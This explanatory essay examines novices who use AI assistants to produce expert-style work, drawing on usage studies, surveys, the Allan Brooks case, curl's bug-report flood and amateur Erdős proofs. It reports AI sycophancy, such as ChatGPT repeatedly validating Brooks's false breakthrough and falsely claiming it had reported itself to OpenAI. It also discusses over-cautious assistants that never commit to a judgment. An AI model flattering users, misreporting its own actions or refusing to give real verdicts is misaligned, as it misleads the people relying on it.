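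Some users don't want to learn. Maier and colleagues accept that a complete answer is the right response to someone who wants an email drafted or a tax return filled in. The manager's case is less clear. She may have no interest in statistics and want only to cut missed appointments, in which case a lesson on evaluating predictions would delay her. But if she publishes under her own name, she will have to answer reviewers' questions without the assistant choosing her words. If the assistant doesn't know which she intends, it could ask.

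### The study modes on offer

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer versions of the tutoring approach, called ChatGPT Study Mode, Gemini Guided Learning and Claude Learning Mode. All three emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. In their review of earlier research, Maier and colleagues cite only the companies' announcements for these modes, and none of the trials described here tested one.

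The results from GPT Tutor may not apply to general study modes. Teachers chose the problems for GPT Tutor and supplied solutions and notes on likely mistakes, while a general study mode has only what the user types in. Its users can also switch back to ordinary answers, which the students in Turkey could not do.

A study mode also depends on the user knowing she has something to learn. The manager thinks her method is finished, so she has no reason to turn one on. Maier and colleagues suggest that general-purpose assistants could give feedback on use by default, since it doesn't require withholding anything. In their example, an assistant solves a student's fifth calculus problem of the week, points out that it has been making the key choice each time, and offers a few problems for practising that choice. For the manager, the assistant could point out that it has picked every measure of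 success in her draft, then offer to help her choose one herself.

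## Usage records and surveys

In the trials, researchers chose the task and decided what help people got. The clinic manager chose her own project and assistant. Evidence on people like her comes from records of real conversations and from surveys. The records contain what people typed and the surveys contain what they say about themselves, so neither is a test of understanding.

### Finished products and the questions people ask about them

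Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from one week in January 2026. A filter first removed greetings, test messages and small talk. Claude Sonnet 4 then answered 11 yes-or-no questions about each remaining conversation, such as whether the user had specified a format or questioned Claude's reasoning.

Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for a document, code, an interactive tool or a similar product, in 12.3% of the conversations. The approximate rates below are derived from two figures Anthropic published for each behaviour, the overall rate and the gap between the two kinds of conversation.

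| What the user did | No finished product | Finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 49% | 64% |
| Gave examples of what they wanted | 39% | 53% |
| Specified a format | 28% | 43% |
| Refined the work over several messages | 85% | 94% |
| Pointed out missing context | 21% | 16% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 16% | 13% |

Fact-checking, which was even rarer, was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations with a finished product. So people who wanted a product gave Claude more instructions but challenged it less. The gap in questioning is probably not due to chance, but it amounts to fewer than 40 of the 1,209 conversations with a product. Most people didn't question Claude's reasoning, with or without a product.

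The drop is more striking because users who refined their work were generally 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Conversations with a product involved more refining, so one would expect more questioning. (Some of that 5.6 probably reflects length, since a single instance anywhere in a conversation earned a "yes" and longer conversations offer more chances.)

Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. But it also notes that accuracy may matter less for some products, such as screen designs, and that people may check the work outside the conversation. If the manager ran her program or showed the draft to a colleague, the record of her conversation wouldn't show it. The record can also overstate scrutiny, because a user who asks Claude to explain its rationale counts as having questioned it even if she can't follow the explanation.

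The rates held steady across days of the week and six languages, so the classification was consistent, though not necessarily accurate. The analysis also doesn't separate novices from experts. Someone who asks nothing about a piece of code may be an experienced programmer who can see that it works, or someone like the manager who doesn't know what to ask. Anthropic didn't grade how serious any lapse was or include user ratings.

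Users told Claude how to interact with them in only 30% of conversations. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "Push back if my assumptions are wrong." Such an instruction might well have helped the manager, but she had no reason to give it, just as she had no reason to use the study modes.

### Conversations in which people gave up their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for those that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

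To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three problems.
3. Opus described what had happened in the conversations it flagged, and software grouped similar descriptions so that the researchers could read summaries.

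For false beliefs, "mild" covers flattery or leaving a small factual error uncorrected. "Moderate" covers supporting a questionable belief or failing to challenge a misperception, and "severe" covers confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information.

Opus found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Severe cases of the other two problems were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

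These ratings describe what a conversation could do to someone. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. That is probably an underestimate, because people who act on bad advice may never return to say so.

The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that is a lenient standard, because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as being within one level. The rates may also be different now, since about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

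One group of conversations involved people who believed they had made breakthroughs in physics, mathematics, cryptography or computing. Over roughly 15 to 60 exchanges, Claude told them that their work was "GENIUS" or "PhD-LEVEL". They began unsure and became confident that they had solved open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis. Sharma and colleagues rated this group as moderate, so the 0.076% doesn't include it.

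In conversations where the risk of false beliefs was moderate or severe, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and it seldom invented anything. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and in most of these conversations the claims grew as the exchange went on. To avoid this, an assistant has to be careful about its first endorsement, because later ones build on it.

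About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe problem of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The lower rate may not mean that technical conversations are safer, because the method could easily miss someone like the manager. Haiku might discard her conversations as technical. If it kept them, Opus would have to detect that 90% of her patients attend anyway, which is much harder than detecting the word "GENIUS" in capitals.

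The researchers also don't count a loss of skill as harmful in itself. Their example is people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. By that standard, nothing would have gone wrong if the manager's method worked and she couldn't explain why.

### How users rated those conversations

Claude users can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three problems, interactions where it was moderate or severe got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

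Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's moral judgements or instructions against their own values. The method partly explains this difference, because the researchers often recognised cases of users acting against their values by the users' regret, while people with a false belief usually don't know it's false.

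The ratings can't show that users preferred bad answers to good ones, because users saw only one reply to each message. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The share of rated interactions with these problems rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the people leaving ratings had changed.

Still, the pattern matches the experiments on flattery, in which people preferred the chatbots that agreed with them. If the assistant had told the manager that her draft was ready, she would probably have given the answer a thumbs up. A company that trained its assistant to get approval would reward that answer.

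Sharma and colleagues tested a related risk with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used the model to select the highest-scoring replies. The selected replies took over the user's judgement about as often as the replies did on average, so selecting with this model didn't make the problem much worse, but didn't correct it.

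### What workers say about their own checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week whether they had thought critically about their work with it. The participants, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, described 936 real tasks.

For each task, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking. The researchers had first given them examples of critical thinking, which were broad enough to include checking the tone of an email. Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the tasks. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they could do each task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate what the AI produced.

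The next table shows how the odds of reporting critical thinking changed with each extra point of confidence. The last column applies that change to a task that started with a 59% chance.

| One more point of confidence | Odds multiplied by | 59% becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| That the AI can do the task | 0.50 | 42% |
| That I can do it without AI | 1.30 | 65% |
| That I can evaluate the AI's output | 1.36 | 67% |

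People who trusted the AI with a particular task reported less critical thinking, while those who trusted themselves reported more. General trust in AI had no detectable link with critical thinking once the researchers accounted for confidence in the task at hand, so enthusiasm for AI is a poor sign that someone has stopped checking its work.

Lee and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish causation. Trust may make people check less, but people who check may also find mistakes and lose their trust. Easy tasks may also lead people both to trust the tool more and to check it less. One participant who asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional knew it could do that and said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant", which seems reasonable. The analysis accounted for whether someone wanted a new piece of work, information or advice, but not for how difficult the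 task was.

All of this is based on people's reports about their own thinking. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused putting in less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they liked the AI's answer. Participants were also fairly young (72% were under 35) and used AI regularly.

If the link with self-confidence is causal, a warning that lowers novices' confidence could make them check less. However, Lee and colleagues didn't measure skill, and many of the confident participants may simply have been good at their jobs, like a copywriter who is confident because ten years' experience has taught her to spot a bad sentence. Nothing in the survey suggests that the manager's confidence, which comes from two weeks of clear explanations, leads to better checking.

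Participants' own explanations are more useful here than the correlations. Of the 319 participants, 58 said they found it hard to inspect the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject, and 72 said they had trouble getting a better answer even when they saw that something was wrong. Others blamed a lack of time (44) or said they relied on the AI to get it right (83). Someone who knows she can't judge an answer needs a check she can carry out, such as comparing the AI's claim with an outside source, which 114 participants said they had done.

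Researchers can learn more by combining surveys with usage records. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) gives the first results of a survey linked to people's use of Claude, and finds that their expectations and experiences vary with how they use it. Adding a short test of understanding to such a survey could show whether people who ask fewer questions about a finished product also understand it less.

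### Patients who consult a chatbot and a doctor

Some novices use AI to prepare for a conversation with an expert. The best-documented figures concern medicine and come from a survey by the pollster Gallup and the nonprofit West Health. West Health (2026) describes it as a nationally representative survey of more than 5,500 American adults, conducted from October to December 2025. A quarter of adults had used AI for health information or advice.

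Among Americans who had used AI for health information, 59% said they used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards. Eurasia Review's *Millions Of Americans Now Consult AI*, which reprints the survey announcement, reports that 46% said it made them more confident talking with a healthcare provider or asking questions. Yet only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of the information, according to Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.

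These answers are more consistent than they seem. A patient who has learned what the terms on her test results mean can ask a better question without being sure that the chatbot was right. Feeling able to ask questions is also much milder than rejecting a doctor's advice, and the 46% figure doesn't show how many people rejected advice or whether they were right to.

Raynes and Maese also report that about 14 million adults skipped a visit to a healthcare provider after using AI. In a June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 29% of respondents used chatbots to help decide whether to see a provider, and 42% used them to learn more about a diagnosis they had received.

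Some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary. But a patient who skips a visit has only the chatbot's opinion, and if it is mistaken, misses an appointment that may have shown why within minutes. The manager also has only the chatbot's opinion until she shows her draft to a statistician.

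## Cases of novices who brought AI-assisted work to experts

The best-documented novice to show experts his AI-assisted work is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who believed for almost three weeks in May 2025 that he had invented a new kind of mathematics. The New York Times told his story that August, and Milton (2026) later recounted it almost day by day in *Man vs. Machine*.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

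Brooks had dropped out of high school. He had no history of mental illness, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). He had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for work emails, recipes and, as he told Michigan Public (2026), weight-loss tips he never followed. He had come to trust it.

On 6 May he asked ChatGPT about pi and remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". He then suggested that numbers might change over time. Thirty-six messages into the conversation, ChatGPT told him he was putting into words what advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper".

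Brooks had plenty of doubts, and ChatGPT's replies to them probably did as much as its praise to keep the belief alive:

- When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered "Not even remotely crazy" and suggested that he write a manifesto.
- When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.
- When he asked a week later whether the theory existed only inside their conversation, it told him he was "deep in the woods of something real".
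- When his brother told him to snap out of it, it wrote him a long message explaining why he did not have delusions of grandeur.

Each reply explained away a reason for doubt, until almost nothing could count against the theory.

Brooks also looked for evidence outside the conversation. He sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. ChatGPT guided him through running code that supposedly tested the theory on the knapsack problem, which involves finding the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. He had no training in computing and didn't know what the code did. ChatGPT then claimed that he and the chatbot had broken modern encryption, so on 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and cryptographers across North America.

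One cryptographer replied, sent the novice some puzzles to crack with his method, and then stopped answering. Those puzzles were the best check anyone offered him, because they could show whether his method decoded messages. Silence from everyone else was harder to interpret, since busy experts ignore good ideas from strangers as well as bad ones. ChatGPT told him that a security agency was now probably watching him, which gave him a reason to think someone had taken him seriously.

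Brooks consulted a second AI model, Google's Gemini, twice. His first question was leading, and Gemini replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory was viable. Gemini's reply did not assess whether it was, but ChatGPT wholeheartedly agreed with the compliment.

By 24 May dozens more researchers had ignored Brooks, and he tried again in a new Gemini chat with a more neutral question. He asked it to suppose he had created a framework that let ChatGPT solve knapsack problems with record efficiency, and to estimate the odds that the framework was wrong. Gemini put the chance of a real discovery at "approaching 0%" and replied that ChatGPT was more likely mirroring its user's excitement. Brooks asked whether ChatGPT's tests against real benchmarks were false too, and Gemini replied that they were. He passed each chatbot's replies to the other for half an hour, until ChatGPT agreed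 that none of it was real.

Gemini based its answer on a short description of the work and on the fact that such discoveries are extremely rare. It had not found a mistake in the mathematics, and it would have given the same answer to someone who had really made such a discovery. Its point that ChatGPT could not have done the calculations it reported was more useful, because those results were Brooks's main evidence.

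Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's own safety tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages between Brooks and ChatGPT. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and praised him as unique in 91%. ChatGPT also assured Brooks that it had reported itself to OpenAI for human review, but Nolan reports that it had no way to do so.

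Brooks is now suing OpenAI, and Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out his allegations, which a court has yet to decide. The chat record is better evidence than either side's account. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company has since improved how the system responds to people in distress. But Brooks was enjoying himself on the first evening, as the clinic manager is, and a system that checks only for distress would not have flagged either of them.

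### Advice for people who think they have a breakthrough

By September 2025, enough people had had similar experiences that a researcher who writes as eggsyntax published advice for them on the forum LessWrong. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) begins by observing that AI has fooled many more people than it has helped make a real breakthrough. It then lists warning signs, which fit Brooks almost perfectly. The idea came out of a long conversation, or one with the assistant's memory turned on. It often mixes fields in which the person has never published, such as physics, cryptography and consciousness, and the assistant may have told them that they aren't crazy.

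The post proposes three steps:

1. Ask a leading model that knows nothing of the earlier conversations, and decide beforehand how much its answer will count. Give it a document describing the work and ask whether the work is valid and new and whether the mathematics is correct. The suggested prompt doesn't reveal whose work it is, because models often validate work that users present as their own. It also tells the model to keep several hypotheses in mind and give each a probability.
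2. State a specific, measurable hypothesis and design an experiment that would expose it if it were false. Register the prediction and the planned analysis publicly, then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the evidence and politely ask people for feedback.

Brooks's two questions to Gemini show how much the wording of the first step matters. eggsyntax also warns people not to take criticism back to the assistant that has been helping them, because it may persuade them that the criticism is wrong. Brooks did this, and ChatGPT defended itself. He avoided being persuaded because he also took ChatGPT's defence back to Gemini.

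The clinic manager would not recognise herself in the warning signs, because she is predicting missed appointments and nobody has told her she is a genius. The first step might still help her, especially if her draft mentions that 90% of patients attend. The second could mislead her. If she registered a prediction that her method would be right for at least 88% of next month's appointments, it would probably come true. But the same prediction would probably also come true for a rule that everybody attends. The post also advises readers to ask what their theory predicts that other theories don't, which would expose the flaw if she thought of "everybody attends" as a rival theory.

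One commenter objected that the second step sets too high a bar, because scientists can do useful work without a hypothesis or an experiment of their own, and amateurs might feel that the rules exist to keep them out. The commenter would rather ask whether a person knows the current state of the field. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the strict version, because people who have been fooled would assume that any exception applied to them. The strict version raises some false alarms but reaches more of the people who are wrong.

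Another reader recognised their own project in the post's general warning signs and recalled in the comments feeling crushed. They then half-convinced themselves that the post didn't apply to them and kept working.

### Security reports at curl

When a novice sends an expert a false result, the expert loses time too. The programmer Daniel Stenberg has kept unusually good records of this lost time. He created curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, which he estimates is used in up to 30 billion places. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in curl, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones. But by then people were asking chatbots to find flaws and submitting whatever the chatbots produced.

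*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report that claimed a new kind of attack on curl. The report looked like an expert's work and included a demonstration and the output of a debugging session. But the function it described did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, says he wasted far too much time on it.

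Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report takes three or four of the curl team's seven members half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in 20 was genuine, so the team spent 30 to 240 hours for every real flaw, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

Many of the people who sent these reports seemed to think they were helping. When the team asked them a question, the answer often read like a chatbot's apology, which suggests that they couldn't explain their own report. But AI didn't account for all the bad reports. About 95% of the 2025 submissions turned out not to be real vulnerabilities, while Stenberg classed only about 20% of submissions as "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports.

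The next table combines his figures from those two sources with later ones from *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026).

| Period | Volume of reports | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI reports | – | About 1 in 6 |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Early 2026 | – | 1 in 20 to 1 in 30 |
| April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The project tried several remedies. It required people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026, and a few days later Stenberg saw little sign that this had made much difference.

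From March, the worthless reports practically disappeared. Almost every report still involved AI, but most were good. Twice as many reports with three times the success rate would mean about six times as many real flaws. Ending the rewards may have helped, and the project had also changed the website it used to take reports. But maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

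The people sending reports may understand no more than they did in 2025, but their assistants may be right more often. If so, a warning based on the 2025 success rate would now discourage people from reporting real flaws. Stenberg has used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed, and he insists that a capable person has to decide which findings are real.

Good reports also take work to handle. According to a post by Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), the curl team was getting more than one report a day by May, four to five times the 2024 rate. His wife had begun to worry about his hours. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) reports that the team stopped taking security reports on 1 July and planned to resume on 3 August. Pinggy, a software company, blames AI slop for the break, but in his own posts from that spring Stenberg complained about the number of credible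 reports.

### Amateurs with correct proofs

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, and in 2026 amateurs began to solve some of them with AI. Liam Price is 23, has no formal training in mathematics and has not been to university, according to Nature. He used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196, which had been open for about 60 years. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 4, 6 and 9. The proof's strategy surprised specialists, and Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that experts think the method may have further uses.

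Price's contribution was small. A reader of pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem* posted the prompt, which consists of the problem and about 50 other words. Those words are instructions to give a complete proof or disproof without searching the internet, and a note that the argument may need creative ideas. The model, GPT-5.4 Pro, ran for 80 minutes. Price did not know which problem he had solved, according to Heise's *Creative solution*.

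Price and Brooks had similar backgrounds in mathematics, and both relied on ChatGPT. But Price had a newer model and a precise question posed by someone else, and he asked for a proof or a disproof without favouring either. Brooks had a vague idea of his own and spent weeks talking with ChatGPT about how good it was. Price also doesn't seem to have mistaken the proof for a sign of his own ability. If ChatGPT had warned him that untrained people almost never solve such problems, the warning would have been accurate about past attempts but misleading about this proof.

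Benjamin Grayzel, a master's student in computer science, probably brought more knowledge to his problem. He had heard that amateurs were solving Erdős problems with AI and wanted to see whether it was true. He used Gemini 3 Pro to find the first complete solution to problem 659, according to Dartmouth's *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem* (2026).

Price's proof was correct, but language models also write convincing proofs of false statements. Someone who can't follow a proof therefore needs a specialist or a proof-checking program to verify it.

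### Patients who learned how trials work

People could learn a field quickly and teach its experts something long before AI assistants existed. In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS and their supporters set out to change how researchers tested new treatments, as the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995). Few of these activists had scientific training. They read trial plans and journal articles, went to conferences, found sympathetic doctors and scientists to teach them, and taught one another the vocabulary.

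Many researchers wanted tidy trials that excluded patients who took other medicines. The activists replied that real patients often take several medicines, so the results might not apply to them. They also knew that desperate participants were secretly breaking the rules, for instance by sharing pills, so the trials were less tidy than they looked. Some statisticians already had similar worries. Researchers eventually opened trials to a wider range of patients and gave activists seats on the committees that planned them.

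The activists knew how patients behaved, just as the clinic manager knows why her patients stay away. Unlike her, they learned the science over months and years, among people who argued with them, so they had many chances to find out which of their ideas were wrong. Besides being right, they had leverage, because researchers needed patients to join the trials and the activists could influence whether they did.

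### Quotas and videos

The curl team can usually determine whether a reported flaw exists, but a research paper often takes much longer to check. In 2026, two institutions changed their rules because AI had made papers so easy to produce.

Researchers post papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review. Its monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the limit a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose to 42,152 that month.

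This rule limits only the number of submissions, so it would let through the manager's one flawed draft and delay an expert's third sound paper of the month.

The other was STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are made public with the authors' names. The last two conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and by November the list for 2027 had 1,665.

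Of these rules, only the video requirement tests understanding. The limit of five restricts volume, and publishing the names gives people a reason to be careful. The video is an imperfect test because an author can read out an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. Making the video may still help some authors notice gaps in their understanding.

A video also can't show whether a result is true. Price might have struggled to make one about his correct proof, while Brooks would probably have gladly made one in mid-May. A live conversation is harder to fake than a video. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) from a group of theory faculty, who urge hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

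### People who never become a case

Journalists wrote about Brooks because his belief was extreme and about Price because his proof was correct. They had no reason to write about someone who gave ChatGPT an Erdős problem and got nonsense, or who asked whether an idea was new and learned that it wasn't. The cases show that an assistant can endorse worthless work and that a skeptical one could have discouraged a correct result, but not which error is more common. The curl project counts the reports it receives, but not how many come from novices. The share that proved genuine roughly tripled in under a year, so even a good count of both errors would need frequent updating.

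## Arguments for warning, withholding endorsement and teaching

Nobody has measured how much of novices' AI-assisted work is sound, so an assistant that answers the clinic manager risks either falsely reassuring her or needlessly alarming her. Whether it should warn her, withhold endorsement or teach her depends on how bad each mistake would be and on how much it can fairly assume about someone it knows only from what she types.

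### The case for a warning

Honesty is one reason to warn her. The assistant has good grounds to think that someone with two weeks of statistics won't find the errors in her own draft by rereading it. She would want to know that, and a friend who knew it and kept quiet would be letting her down. A warning takes seconds to read and may help her avoid a retraction, which can harm a career for years. It can also cover mistakes the assistant has missed, unlike a list of the faults it has found.

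But the assistant is guessing that the manager is overconfident, and it can't see that her sister teaches statistics and has read every page. She may not be overconfident at all, like the people in the British fractions trial who underrated themselves. Even a correct guess may insult her, because she asked about her draft and got a remark about herself. And if she reads the same remark every evening, she'll soon stop noticing it. OpenAI (2025) recognises a similar problem in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave: users who are asked to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of confirming everything.

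A defender of warnings can answer the first two complaints by having the assistant warn about the work instead of the person. "I wrote this code, and I haven't tested it on new patients" would be just as true if the manager were a professor, so it isn't a judgment of her ability. The assistant can keep her from tuning the warning out by saving it for when she is about to act, such as when she asks about publishing. She still wouldn't learn from it what is wrong with the draft.

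### A threshold for warning

Suppose a warning gains b when the user is overconfident and costs c when she isn't, and let p be the probability that she is overconfident. On average, warning her gains pb and costs (1 − p)c. It is worth doing when pb > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

p > c/(b + c)

If a needless warning does 1 unit of harm and a needed one does 4 units of good, the assistant should warn when the probability that the warning is needed is above 1/5, or 20%. If a needed warning does 19 units of good, because it might prevent something serious, the threshold falls to 1/20, or 5%.

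Low thresholds produce many false alarms. If 6 of every 100 users are overconfident, the assistant can't tell which ones, and b is 19, then under the formula it should warn all 100. The 6 needed warnings add 114 and the 94 needless ones subtract 94, so the net benefit is 20 even though 94% of the warnings are false alarms.

That calculation assumes people heed the warning. If only one overconfident user in ten acts on it, the average gain drops from 19 to 1.9 and the threshold rises from 5% to 34%, so the assistant should keep quiet. The formula also leaves out the effect of each warning on later ones. If every warning, needed or not, makes later ones easier to ignore, and the harm from this is k, the threshold becomes (c + k)/(b + c). With b = 4 and both c and k equal to 1, it doubles from 20% to 40%. All these values are invented.

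A bigger problem is that p describes her state of mind, while the harm comes from flaws in the draft. A paper can be sound or bad whether its writer is cocky or modest. The assistant would do better to ask how likely the draft is to contain a serious error, because it can learn a good deal about that by reading the draft. In the manager's case, it would notice that 90% of her patients attend, so it could be nearly certain that the 91% doesn't show what she thinks. If it has misread her, she loses a minute correcting it. An objection that specific clears any reasonable threshold. Once the assistant has raised it, a general remark about beginners adds little except a reminder that the draft may have other faults.

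### Withholding endorsement

An endorsement is informative only if the assistant would have withheld it from worse work. Suppose 100 novices each submit a draft, 30 of the drafts are sound, and the assistant endorses 24 of the sound ones and 7 of the flawed ones. An endorsed draft then has a 77% chance of being sound (24 of 31), and an unendorsed one has a 9% chance (6 of 69). If the assistant endorses all 100 drafts, an endorsed draft has a 30% chance of being sound, the same as before the assistant reviewed it.

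The same is true if it declines to endorse any of them. This is a serious objection to withholding endorsement, because a company that fears embarrassment may find it safest to have its assistant never commit to a judgment. The manager and someone with an excellent paper would then get the same polite paragraph about the limits of AI. To avoid that, the assistant has to judge the draft on its merits, endorse good work when it can, and say what it checked.

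An assistant that judges the work and not the person gives the same draft the same verdict whoever sends it. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a score for a proof by Mike and then for an identical proof by Maria, and says the scores should match. Unlike a name, the author's experience can matter for claims that the assistant has to take on trust. If a statistician writes that she kept her test data separate, the assistant has more reason to believe it than if the manager writes it, because the manager may not know what that involves. Experience shouldn't affect the verdict on anything the assistant can check.

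The assistant should say what it checked, because users read more into its replies than it intends. If it corrects the grammar, runs the code and replies that everything looks good, the manager may think it has approved her method. It can prevent this by saying, "I've read the draft, but I haven't run the code on your records."

The assistant can keep helping with the draft while withholding its approval. One objection is that better prose makes a flawed paper more likely to fool a reviewer. That's a good reason to address the flaw first, or to state it in the draft as a limitation, but a poor reason to stop helping. If the assistant refuses to help, the manager can take the paper to another assistant, which may not mention the flaw.

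### Outsiders and their evidence

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) describes trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they aren't. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could cure colds and treat diseases. To count as an expert on Ballantyne's account, a person needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. His article concentrates on scholars, but *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) also includes untrained novices who claim knowledge they don't have.

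Ballantyne distinguishes investigating a question outside one's competence, which can be proper, from holding a confident opinion about it. An assistant can apply this distinction by helping the manager investigate for as long as she likes while declining to endorse a conclusion that her evidence doesn't support.

He also discusses "hybridized" questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. Predicting missed appointments is surely one. The manager lacks a statistician's skills, but she has evidence that a statistician who has never worked at the clinic would lack, such as the fact that the bus from the east side stopped running in March. If the assistant treats her only as an outsider to statistics, it ignores evidence needed to answer the question.

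Ballantyne allows that novices can sometimes responsibly accept an answer on an expert's word, so the manager could reasonably rely on the assistant if it were reliable and had checked her method. The danger is that she believes the method works because the assistant explained it confidently, while the assistant calls the draft ready because she seems satisfied.

### What the assistant can and can't check

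Withholding endorsement takes more care when the assistant can't check a claim. Suppose a gardener reports that crushed eggshells kept blight off his tomatoes, after he treated 12 plants and left 12 alone. The assistant can check his arithmetic and point out that 24 plants is a small sample, but it can't check whether the treated plants stood in the sunnier bed. It shouldn't endorse his conclusion, but it should make clear that it isn't calling him wrong. It could suggest a better test, such as tossing a coin next year to decide which plants get eggshells.

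In other cases the assistant may be able to check the work better than the user or most experts can. Liam Price, an amateur, solved an Erdős problem with ChatGPT. If an assistant had verified his proof line by line with a proof-checking program, it should have told him plainly that the proof was correct, and kept saying so even if a professor doubted it, unless the professor could point to a mistake.

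Such a check covers only the statement that someone typed into the program, which may differ slightly from the problem Erdős posed, so the assistant has to compare the two. The assistant can also endorse the proof without telling Price he is ready to lecture on it.

### Teaching and epistemic paternalism

A verdict helps the manager fix only one draft, but if she learns to compare any prediction method with the simplest possible rule, she can catch this flaw in her next project and in other people's. She can also better judge the assistant's claims, which protects her when the assistant is wrong.

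A novice may not want the lesson, though. Someone who asks a plumber whether her boiler is safe doesn't expect to be tested on how it works. Philosophers discuss a more general version of this complaint in debates about epistemic paternalism. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, defines epistemic paternalism as the thesis that interfering with a person's inquiry is justified when it is likely to improve her epistemically, for instance by giving her truer beliefs.

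Alvin Goldman wrote the founding article on epistemic paternalism in 1991, and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the idea at book length in 2013. In one of Goldman's examples, a judge keeps hearsay and a defendant's past crimes from the jury because jurors may be more likely to reach the truth without them. The judge breaks a rule quoted by Joshi (2025) in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, which says that, at least from a purely epistemic point of view, anyone who controls the evidence must share everything relevant that they can provide at negligible cost. Paternalists also act without asking permission. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* gives the example of a school that set its curriculum without consulting the students.

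By these standards a warning isn't paternalistic, because it adds information and withholds none. Withholding a verdict that the assistant doesn't have isn't paternalistic either. But a hint can be, because the assistant could explain in one sentence why the 91% proves so little and withholds that explanation for the manager's own good. The assistant also has a weaker excuse than the judge, who hides evidence so that the jury will reach the right verdict, because the manager would probably reach the right verdict about her draft sooner if the assistant just told her.

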